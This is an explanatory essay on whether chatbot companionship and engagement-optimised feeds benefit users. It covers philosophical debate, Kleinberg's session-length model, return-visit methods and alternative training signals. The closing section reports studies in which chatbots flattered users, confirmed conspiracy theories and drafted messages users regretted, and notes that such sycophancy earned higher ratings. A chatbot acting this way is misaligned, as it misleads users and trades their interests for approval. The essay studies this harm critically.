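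Chatbots seem different from cars because they talk as if they had feelings. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding. The software is working perfectly when Lamentbot sounds most miserable. Similarly, a user who wants to cheer up her chatbot companion may be concerned about a character the software presents, and cheering up that character would not benefit the software.

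This argument depends on whether the chatbot has interests of its own. A reader called Daniel asked Helton why desires that could be satisfied or frustrated wouldn't be enough for it to have interests, and how anyone can be confident that language models have no such desires. Helton replied to another reader that desires probably require feelings or sensory experience, which these models lack. She compared them to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions but has no desires. The comparison shows that complex learning isn't enough for desire, but a system that also talks, plans and pursues goals might still have desires, so Daniel's question remains partly open.

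On the other side, Farzulla (2025) argues from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Farzulla concludes that friendship doesn't depend on what the friend is made of and doesn't require consciousness. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, had already set out a detailed version of the case. They think two parties are friends if each wishes the other well and their interactions are mostly rewarding for both.

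Weijers and Munn's best argument concerns people with depersonalisation disorder, who can feel detached from their own emotions. One person who had recovered described knowing only "academically" that you love your family. It would be cruel and wrong to say that such people have no friends, but they still have lives that can go well or badly, and they can still value their friends. The example shows only that friendship doesn't require warm feelings, and Weijers and Munn need to show more than that.

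They also hold that a chatbot wishes its user well if its goals include her good, and that it finds the interaction rewarding if it receives positive ratings. Weijers and Munn say that a con artist who spends months being pleasant to a victim is not a friend, because the pleasantness serves another aim. If a company designs a chatbot to keep people talking even when it does them no good, as Muldoon and Parke fear, the chatbot would be more like the con artist than a friend. So even on this generous account of friendship, whether a chatbot is a friend depends partly on its goals, which the user's attitudes don't reveal.

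Weijers and Munn's evidence that users benefit from Replika, a companion app, also relies on revealed preference. They reason that people who keep using it when they could stop probably find it rewarding. But strong wanting or a lack of other company could also explain why people stay.

Another hidden fact is that a company controls the companion. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) observes that philosophers usually discuss the user and the AI as if they were alone. The company is a third party that can change the companion. Human friends can change too, but not usually because of a company's decision. Some users have returned to a companion they had talked to for months or years and found what seemed like somebody else.

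Some philosophers accept that chatbots fall short as friends without dismissing them. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius thinks that chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, at least for now. Plenty of human friendships aren't ideal either, and chatbots can be fun, give useful advice and help some people talk better with their human friends. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) adds that Aristotle required reciprocity, but Epicurean and Confucian ethics find moral worth in unequal relationships, such as those between mentor and student or parent and child. These examples support chatbot friendship less than they seem to, because a mentor or parent does care about the other person.

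Helton goes further than most critics. In a second essay, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), she argues that relationships which mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves because they obstruct the use of a person's capacity for friendship. Her claim is easier to accept when someone talks to a chatbot instead of her friends than when she talks to it while waiting for a bus.

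### The contented user who knows what the chatbot is

Some users do seem to be both informed and content. In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), most participants denied that their AI had a will of its own, yet all of them said they felt loved. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that other users often wondered whether their companion's warmth was genuine or simulated.

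Even a user who gives the right answer may not always feel that it is true. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. She may know that nobody is listening and still feel that somebody is. If so, her approval of the chatbot may depend on a feeling she would call mistaken, even though every belief she states is true.

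In this respect, the chatbot is less like Nozick's machine than like a pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven describe, which gives people pleasure without changing what they perceive. In their study, 53% of people were willing to take the pill, and 29% were willing to enter the machine. Many people seem to mind losing touch with the world more than having feelings that don't fit it. A user who understands what her chatbot is hasn't lost touch with the world, so she has given up less than someone in the machine.

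Hedonists and many desire theorists will say that such a user lacks nothing she needs. Objective-list theorists will say that the chatbot still isn't her friend, but that alone doesn't make her evenings counterfeit, any more than it would if she spent them doing crosswords. Her evenings become a counterfeit friendship only if the chatbot takes the place of a friend, for example if she confides in it and stops looking for anyone else. If she treats it as a diary that answers back, she may lack friends, but the chatbot isn't a counterfeit one.

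How much time a hollow good takes up also matters. Sumner thinks it would be "excessively puritanical" to say that an evening of reality is always better than an evening of illusion. Someone with several close friends who spends an hour a week with a chatbot loses little, even if an objective-list theory is true, but someone who has nobody but the chatbot may lose one of the most important goods in life.

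### Scoring the cases

The table applies the tests to the four cases and to the woman with the false friend. It assumes the late-night viewer found most clips dull and wanted to stop, and that the chatbot user is informed and content. "Caught" means a test rejects a hollow good, and "correct" means it passes a real one.

| Case | Real or hollow? | Wanting and liking | Regret | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
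| **Late-night videos** | Hollow | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| **Month with a chatbot** | Disputed | Passes; a miss if friendship requires care | Passes; a miss if friendship requires care | Passes; a miss if friendship requires care |
| **Evening with an old friend** | Real | Correct | Correct, but a false alarm if she oversleeps and blames the evening | Correct |
| **Hour of hard practice** | Real | Correct if wanting means a felt pull; a false alarm if it means effort | Correct | Correct |
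| **False friend** | Hollow | Miss | Miss | Miss until she learns the truth; then caught if she minds |

Measuring the musician's felt pull and asking about the evening without hindsight would prevent both false alarms, but the misses are harder to fix. No question we ask the woman about her false friend's company will expose him unless somebody first tells her what he says behind her back. If friendship requires care, the contented user's chatbot isn't her friend, but no question about her feelings will show this, because she already knows the facts and approves.

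The tests can therefore detect counterfeits that disappoint people, whether during the activity, the next morning or when they learn the truth. Detecting a counterfeit that never disappoints requires checking facts beyond people's reactions, such as whether the claims in a seemingly educational video are true, or how a false friend behaves when the other person isn't there.

A company could disclose what it designed its chatbot to do and how it can change the chatbot. It is much harder to establish whether the chatbot can care about anyone, and philosophers don't agree on what would count as evidence, but researchers can at least ask users what they believe. If a user would stop talking to her chatbot on learning that it felt nothing for her, her approval depends on whether it does, which nobody can yet tell her with certainty. Her approval is therefore weaker evidence than that of a user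 who would carry on either way.

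## Why time spent cannot reveal whether a user benefits

A video platform can record that the late-night viewer watched for two hours, but only she knows that she wanted to stop after ten minutes. In a mathematical model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users can still harm them, because it observes how long they stay but not how much they benefit.

### A user with two minds

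The model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. She watches one item after another, and four numbers describe her session:

- **v** is the average value of an item to her reflective part while that part still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that her reflective part still wants more.
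- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive part. If it does, she goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

At first, her reflective part still benefits. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q).

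Once her reflective part is done, she would like to leave, but she can't do so until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive part. She watches one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each item she wanted is worth v but costs her W, for a net gain of v − W. Each extra item is worth nothing to her reflective part and still costs W. Therefore:

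expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both formulas apply only if she opens the app. Her reflective part decides whether to open it by considering the whole session, including the extra items, and she stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

### Sessions of the same length

Suppose that W = 1 and v = 2, so each item she wants is worth twice as much as the alternative.

| p | q | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Benefit |
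|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, only the pull on her impulsive part changes. Her sessions get longer and she gains less from them. In the last row, nothing pulls on her impulsive part, and she watches ten items because she wants ten. A platform that sees an average of ten items can't tell whether she gained ten units of benefit or none.

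Looking at individual session lengths instead of the average doesn't help, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the probability of every length unchanged. For example, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 give an average session of six items and a benefit of 14 when v is 4. Swapping p and q gives the same distribution of session lengths but a benefit of only 2.

The model separates the time a person wanted to spend from the time she spent beyond that. This fits the survey by Ahmed and colleagues, in which going over the time people had intended to spend predicted regret better than session length did.

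Time spent can also be a misleading measure when the impulsive part plays no role. Suppose a viewer wants to learn how to fix a tap. A good set of videos has v = 2 and q = 0.8, so she watches five and gains 5. A padded set has v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, so she needs ten and gains only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if one set of content maximizes time and another maximizes benefit, the first either has a stronger impulsive pull or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

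They also show that maximizing time gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if nothing on the platform has much impulsive pull and all items are about equally valuable. They compare this to a host who can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. But a platform needs evidence other than time to know whether it meets these conditions.

### Why maximizing time removes the benefit

Suppose the platform can change only p, perhaps by choosing clips that end on a cliffhanger. It raises p slightly, sees longer sessions and concludes that the viewer likes the change. It then raises p again, with the same result.

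This works as long as she keeps opening the app. She stops when the expected benefit falls below zero, so the longest sessions she will accept have an expected benefit of exactly zero. In the example, that happens at p = 5/6, when she watches five items she wanted and five she didn't. If p rises any further, she stays away, and her use drops from ten items to none.

The platform therefore sees her sessions grow steadily longer until she suddenly leaves, so session length gives it no warning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this pattern could explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey".

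Impulsive pull isn't always bad, since something that grabs a person's attention may also be worth more to her on reflection. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in p raises v by 0.08, starting from p = 0 and v = 2. At p = 0.5, sessions last six items and the benefit is 6, compared with 5 at the start. A platform that stopped there would have helped her. If it kept maximizing time, it would stop at p of about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 14 items and the benefit is again zero.

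### Learning from return visits

The impulsive part keeps the viewer watching, but in this model only the reflective part decides whether she opens the app. Her visits might therefore reveal whether she benefits from it, even though the length of her sessions can't.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because people with the best alternatives stop visiting first. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a person visits only if W, the value of her alternative per item, is below 10 divided by the expected session length. That threshold is 2 at p = 0 and about 1.1 at p = 0.8. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the platform has probably become harder to leave without becoming more valuable.

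By the same calculation, someone with nobody else to talk to has a low W and may return to a companion chatbot every evening, even if it gives her very little. Her visits show at most that she expects it to be better than her alternatives.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) estimates benefit from return visits. It drops the assumption that a person either visits or stays away entirely, and allows impulse to cause some visits. It assumes instead that impulse and benefit bring people back on different timescales. A session of clickbait may tempt someone to return within hours, while a useful session keeps bringing her back over a longer period.

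They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and aftershocks. Here, the events are visits:

visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. μ is the background rate of visits that no earlier session caused. α₁ is the expected number of further visits a session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the expected number it triggers through benefit. Both depend on what the person saw. β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

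In the simulations, the effect of impulse decays at rate β₁ = 4 and the effect of benefit at rate β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, the effect of impulse halves every four hours and the effect of benefit every 17 hours. When a session is expected to trigger as many visits through impulse as through benefit, impulse contributes more to the visit rate for the first 11 hours and benefit contributes more after that. The platform can estimate a person's impulsive and reflective tastes separately by comparing what she saw before quick returns with what she saw before later ones. It can then recommend items using only her reflective tastes.

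Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects under certain conditions. One is that the effects fade at different rates. When they made the rates equal in a simulation, their estimates of what the simulated user valued became very inaccurate. Another is that what a person sees can't depend on when she visited before. Real feeds probably break this condition, because they adjust to what people did on earlier visits.

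The method also needs a lot of data. In the test that varied the fading rates, it learned from 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if those users value the same things.

In the simulations, recommendations based on estimated benefit achieved the highest possible score. Those based on a mixture of impulse and benefit scored only about half as high once the two conflicted slightly. But the simulated users returned for the reasons the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real people do.

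### Returns caused by notifications and habit

People often open an app without judging that it is worthwhile. *Citizens Versus the Internet* explains that notifications arriving at unpredictable times can turn phone checking into a powerful habit. A notification can also trigger wanting, whether or not the person expects to enjoy what follows.

The app one sec provides some evidence of how often people open apps without thinking. When a user tries to open an app she has chosen to restrict, one sec makes her wait, by default for six seconds, and then asks whether she wants to continue. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed records from 1,039 users over an average of 13 weeks. Most used it to restrict social media. Over time, they tried to open the restricted apps less often, but chose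 to continue in a larger share of those attempts.

This suggests that many of the earlier attempts were automatic, since six seconds is a short wait for something a person has decided to do. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen had earlier tested the app on new users in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. TIME reports that one sec cut attempts to open the chosen app by 57% over six weeks in a study of 280 people. According to Haliburton and colleagues' summary of the earlier experiment, the option to turn back reduced use more than any other part of the design.

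These users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut back, so they probably opened apps automatically more often than most people do. Frederik Riedel, who created one sec, is an author of both papers. We can't tell from the studies what share of all return visits is automatic, but they make it hard to treat every return as a considered decision.

Habit is a particular problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method because it fades slowly. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who had been paid to cut back were still using the apps less several weeks after the payments ended. If a habit formed over many sessions can last for weeks, its effect could be counted as benefit under this method. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may return regardless of their recent experience. They cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term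 use tend to go together, and expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average. Even if it is for a typical video app, it may not be for the people who have the most trouble leaving the app.

A company could remove some of these influences by switching off notifications for a random group of users or adding a short pause before the app opens. If visits fell sharply, few of them had been deliberate. But this test would miss some visits that have little to do with benefit. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study had good reason to keep opening TikTok while their classmates used it, even if they would have preferred a campus without it.

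A product can also be useful without bringing anyone back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The point about time also applies to visits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person wants to understand her lab results. If the explanation is good enough, she may have no reason to come back the next day.

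Using return visits to estimate benefit is different from trying to maximize them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could gain daily users by making the impulsive effect strong enough to keep bringing people back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT. A chatbot could raise these rates by being useful, but also by flattering people or encouraging them to depend on it.

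### What else the person would have done

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which items people choose, where Kleinberg and colleagues look at how long they stay. In their model, each item has some enrichment, *e*, which is what the user really wants to get out of it, and some temptation, *τ*, which is its immediate appeal. She compares the recommended items with whatever else she could do and picks the option with the highest score:

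choice score = λe + (1 − λ)τ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses.

Recommending the most enriching item can fail because the user may not choose it. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned the DVD unwatched after four months. The researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

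Suppose λ is 0.25 and the platform can recommend one of three videos to a student. One evening, her alternative is scrolling through another app (e = 1, τ = 6). Another evening, it is revising for an exam (e = 10, τ = 3). Both alternatives have a choice score of 4.75, so on either evening she watches any video that scores higher.

| Video | e | τ | Choice score | Enrichment if she would otherwise scroll | Enrichment if she would otherwise revise |
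|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 1 (she scrolls) | 10 (she revises) |
| Popular science | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Cats | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

On the first evening, the platform should recommend popular science, which is tempting enough to keep her from scrolling. On the second, it should recommend the documentary, because she will ignore it and revise. She accepts and rejects the same videos on both evenings, so the platform can't tell from her clicks which recommendation would help her.

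Anwar and colleagues therefore add two kinds of information. They use ratings, assuming that people weigh enrichment more when rating an item than when choosing it. They also assume that the platform knows how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which it could learn from short surveys.

In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method produced more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's content was better than the alternatives, recommendations based on clicks produced more enrichment than those based on enrichment alone, because they kept people from doing something worse. This supports using engagement, but only for a platform that knows its users would otherwise spend their time badly.

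The researchers also tested the method on a random sample of users and films from MovieLens, a dataset of real film ratings. The data didn't include which films people had been offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They then fitted their model to the result and treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared methods. Their method again performed best, but the comparison assumed that users behave as their model describes.

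### What the two-part model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that long sessions could be worthless, not that they are. Nobody has measured p and q for TikTok or a companion chatbot. Real platforms also record much more than session length, and some of it could help show whether users benefit. For example, if many people leave when the app suggests a break, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted.

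The model assumes that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit, so the benefit never falls below zero. Suppose the viewer believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, with the other numbers as before. She expects four extra items and a benefit of 1, so she opens the app. She then watches nine extra items and ends up with a benefit of −4. She might learn from a few such nights, but Allcott and colleagues' participants underestimated their future use even after the researchers told them their past use. People who make this mistake could keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off.

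The model also leaves out habit, because p and q stay the same however often she visits. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, and habit accounts for about half of that estimate. If each session makes the next one harder to leave, a small change to the feed could do more harm than the formulas imply.

The model's most important assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues adopt openly, is that the reflective part's preferences are the person's actual ones and so define what counts as benefit. But the woman who learned from her parents that novels are frivolous might reflectively want to stop after one chapter. The model would then count the next five as a pure loss, however much she loved them.

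A hedonist would also count the pleasure of the extra videos. Suppose each one gives the viewer 0.5 units of pleasure that her reflective part ignores. At p = 5/6, her five extra videos add 2.5, so a session worth zero in the model leaves her better off than not visiting. Maximizing time would still leave her worse off than a shorter session, from which she would have gained 5.

The reflective part can also be wrong about what it is getting. If a chatbot user believes the program cares about her, her reflective part may highly value every conversation and want many more. In the model, she has a high v, a high q and a p of zero, so her long evenings look as beneficial as any session can.

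## Which signals a feed or chatbot could be trained on

A company that stops judging its product by time spent needs another measure. The late-night viewer could press a thumbs-up, rate a clip, say the next morning whether she regrets the session, or write down what she would like her feed to show. Some of these signals are closer to wanting or liking, and others are closer to regret or endorsement. Those closest to endorsement tend to be the scarcest.

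Feeds and chatbots learn from signals differently. A feed predicts how a user will respond to each available item, weights the predictions and shows the items with the highest totals. A chatbot writes something new each time, so its developer scores sample replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A poor signal makes a feed choose worse items, but it can worsen the way a chatbot replies to every user.

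### The candidates compared

| Signal | Closest to | Who supplies it | Delay | Cost | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clicks and watch time** | Wanting | Almost every user | Seconds | Almost none | Counts time the user wishes she had spent elsewhere |
| **Return visits** | Wanting or expected benefit | Almost every user | Hours to weeks | Almost none | Habit, notifications, lack of alternatives |
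| **Thumbs-up and thumbs-down** | Liking | Users who choose to rate | Seconds to minutes | Very low | Can reward agreement and flattery |
| **Item-level survey** | Liking or endorsement, depending on wording | A small random sample | Seconds to minutes | Low, but interrupts people | Weak predictions for everyone else |
| **Question about the last session** | Regret | A sample of users who come back | Hours to days | Low, but interrupts people | Learned guilt, undiscovered deception |
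| **Controls and written requests** | Endorsement | A few percent of users for existing controls | None, since users choose in advance | Low | Few users, requests that only sound good |
| **Content scores from a classifier** | The standard its designers chose | No users | Almost none | Moderate | Misjudged content, a disputed standard |
| **Simulated hindsight** | Regret | Models standing in for users | None in real time | Extra computing during training | Outcomes that the simulator gets wrong |
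| **Well-being survey** | How life is going overall | Thousands of volunteers | Weeks to months | High | Effects too small to detect |
| **Written rule** | What its authors endorse | No users | None | Drafting, training and checking | Mistaken authors, a model that doesn't follow the rule |

People supply the first two signals just by using a product, so companies have plenty of both. Classifiers and written rules don't depend on users' reactions, so they could catch a counterfeit that people enjoy and approve of. But they could also overrule a viewer who is right about what is good for her.

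### What seven platforms reported

Companies seldom publish what they learn about signals, so the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up in 2024 is a useful baseline for feeds. Five of the seven platforms already used item-level surveys, which ask about one piece of content, for example whether a post was worth the user's time. A platform asks a small random sample of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It can then use these predictions in ranking, as it does predicted clicks.

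A few very active users often account for most of the clicks on a platform, whereas a random survey is as likely to reach a quiet user as a busy one. But the survey's wording needs care. Workshop participants said it was hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is easy to agree with, so it barely separates a clip that a viewer quite liked from one that taught her something important. YouTube has tried a scale of mostly praise, running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

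People also answer differently when a survey asks whether they like a post than when it asks whether the post is good for the world. The first question measures liking, but the second doesn't quite measure endorsement, because a user can think a post is good for the world without gaining anything from it herself. Some platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers matched their existing quality scores. A question chosen this way measures the company's standard at least as much as the users' views.

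Surveys can still change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models also predicted whether users would keep using the platform long term, but Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence of this.

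Companies also have a strong reason to keep using engagement to rank posts. When some users were given a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. So a platform is more likely to add survey predictions to its ranking than to rank by them alone.

### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Predictions this weak can still be useful, because a feed can choose a few good items from a large supply without predicting every answer well.

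Suppose that predictions and answers are jointly normally distributed, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The gain from choosing the top tenth of items by predicted score then takes three steps to work out:

1. **Cut-off.** The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average.
2. **Average prediction.** The average prediction within that tenth is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share chosen, which is 0.1755 / 0.1, or about 1.755.
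3. **Average answer.** With a correlation of 0.2, the true answers rise by 0.2 for each unit of prediction, so they average 0.2 × 1.755, or about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

The same assumptions show how many of the chosen items users would rate highly.

| How the feed chooses | Average answer | Items rated above average | Items in the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At random** | 0 | 50% | 10% |
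| **By predictions with a correlation of 0.2** | 0.35 | 64% | 17% |
| **By perfect predictions** | 1.755 | 100% | 100% |

In a session of forty clips, the viewer would see about 26 that she rated above average instead of 20. That is a worthwhile improvement for a signal that most users never have to supply, but she would still see about 14 that she rated below average.

The gain shrinks if the feed also ranks by engagement. If the feed gives equal weight to predicted engagement and predicted answers, and engagement is unrelated to the answers, the gain falls from 0.35 to about 0.25. It would usually fall further if engaging items tended to get worse answers. Workshop participants often found that engagement conflicted with measures of quality in this way, especially for political and health content.

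A bigger uncertainty is how closely survey answers match what people endorse. Nobody has published the correlation between the two for a large platform. If it were 0.5, and the predictions were related to endorsement only through the answers, the gain in endorsement would be half as large, about 0.18 standard deviations. The true gain could be larger, because a single tap on a survey is a noisy record of what someone thinks, and noise lowers the measured correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers. The platform that reported 0.2 also said that better predictions were possible in some cases.

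### Why platforms can't train directly on well-being

It is hard to choose between feeds simply by asking people how their lives are going, because changes to ranking usually moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

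To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a simple experiment needs about 6,300 completed surveys in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A large platform can run surveys this large now and then to check a major redesign, but not for each of the hundreds of terms in a ranking formula.

These null results don't show that feeds have no effect on well-being. The experiments changed some users' feeds but didn't change their friends' feeds or the incentives of people who make videos. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos. But a company can't use a signal that barely changes to determine which of two feeds is better.

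Narrower questions are more useful. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that it was hard to increase their general well-being. Some platforms also ask users about their last session when they reopen the app, which is a natural time to ask about regret. This misses users who disliked that session so much that they never came back.

Even narrow signals can mislead a company that measures them too soon. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others (they saw about 0.4% more posts), but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have favoured removing the measures.

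### Scoring content instead of asking users

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds that rely on classifiers, programs that judge what a post is like. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives, using a browser extension to change what people saw. Two alternatives promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

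Together, the five feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Part of this measure is the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one, which fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. A company can therefore change its ranking in this way without losing much engagement, at least when only some of its users get the new feed.

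The results for the users themselves are less encouraging. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and an index of people's recent experiences on the platforms got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The feed with added news reduced hostility by 0.044 but worsened experiences by 0.068. It also didn't measurably increase people's knowledge of the news, so reliable sources alone may not be enough for people to gain real knowledge from a feed.

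The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones did better, reducing hostility by 0.042 standard deviations with no statistically significant worsening of experiences. All these effects might be larger in normal use, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

Classifiers are practical, but they detect whatever their designers choose. Reducing political hostility, for example, is good for a society even if a particular user gets nothing from it. A feed designed to detect counterfeit goods would need classifiers for other qualities, such as whether an educational video is accurate. It would still need some evidence from users about which accurate videos were worth watching.

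### Feeds that take written requests

Users could also say what they want before they start scrolling. Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following an account, but this doesn't mean that the rest are content. In an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Most people seem to accept whatever setting they find, much as Joe takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is at the front.

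A few people's choices can still help others if the platform learns from them. Facebook trained a model on rare negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, and used the model in ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and the most inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

Menus and buttons are too crude for many requests, such as a wish for thoughtful history videos or for no politics after eight in the evening. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people write such requests in ordinary language. Their method adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

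total score = usual score + w × v

Here *v* is how well an item should satisfy the user's request, and *w* is how much the request counts.

A language model could estimate *v* by reading the request alongside each item, but a large platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model judge 220,000 simulated cases, then trained two smaller models to imitate its judgments. One turns the request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives an estimate of *v*. The platform can prepare the items' lists in advance, so each new request needs only one run of a language model.

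In a test with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, each person spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, written requests raised people's sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. People marked 16% of the films as interesting with written requests and 14% with filters alone, which was not a significant difference.

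Carroll and colleagues count that last result as evidence that requests don't reduce engagement. This evidence is weak because pressing a button marked "Interested" is closer to a stated preference than to watching a film. The study also gave requests a weight of 0.995, so the usual predictions probably had little influence. Nobody checked whether people watched the films and were glad they had.

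The method is cheap enough to use now, and it suits the late-night viewer. At noon, she could ask for calm videos after 11 p.m. and nothing that ends on a cliffhanger. But workshop participants doubted that users who ignore a simple button would write full sentences, so a platform might have to ask each user once, when she joins, and remember the answer.

### What a thumbs-up rewards

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seem to directly measure whether a reply helped. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads a user to less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really her own, or actions that conflict with her values. For example, a chatbot might agree without question that a user's partner is manipulating her, then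 write the message that ends the relationship.

A transcript rarely shows what a user did next, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings fell well below average when the transcript contained signs that users had actually adopted value judgements that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

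Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, and still rated their conversations above average even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Ratings, like regret surveys, therefore don't detect deception that users haven't discovered.

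The low ratings for the other two kinds of harm are also weaker evidence than they seem that ratings detect harm. The researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret in the transcript, so it's unsurprising that the same people gave poor ratings. The researchers would not have counted someone who regretted a message a week later without telling Claude. The people who give ratings may also differ from other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply led to it.

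People may prefer sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, even when nothing dramatic follows. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified. People who talked to this version rated its answers 9% higher in quality than people who talked to the other version rated theirs, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They were also surer that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. An experiment with 804 people who read about imaginary conflicts had similar results.

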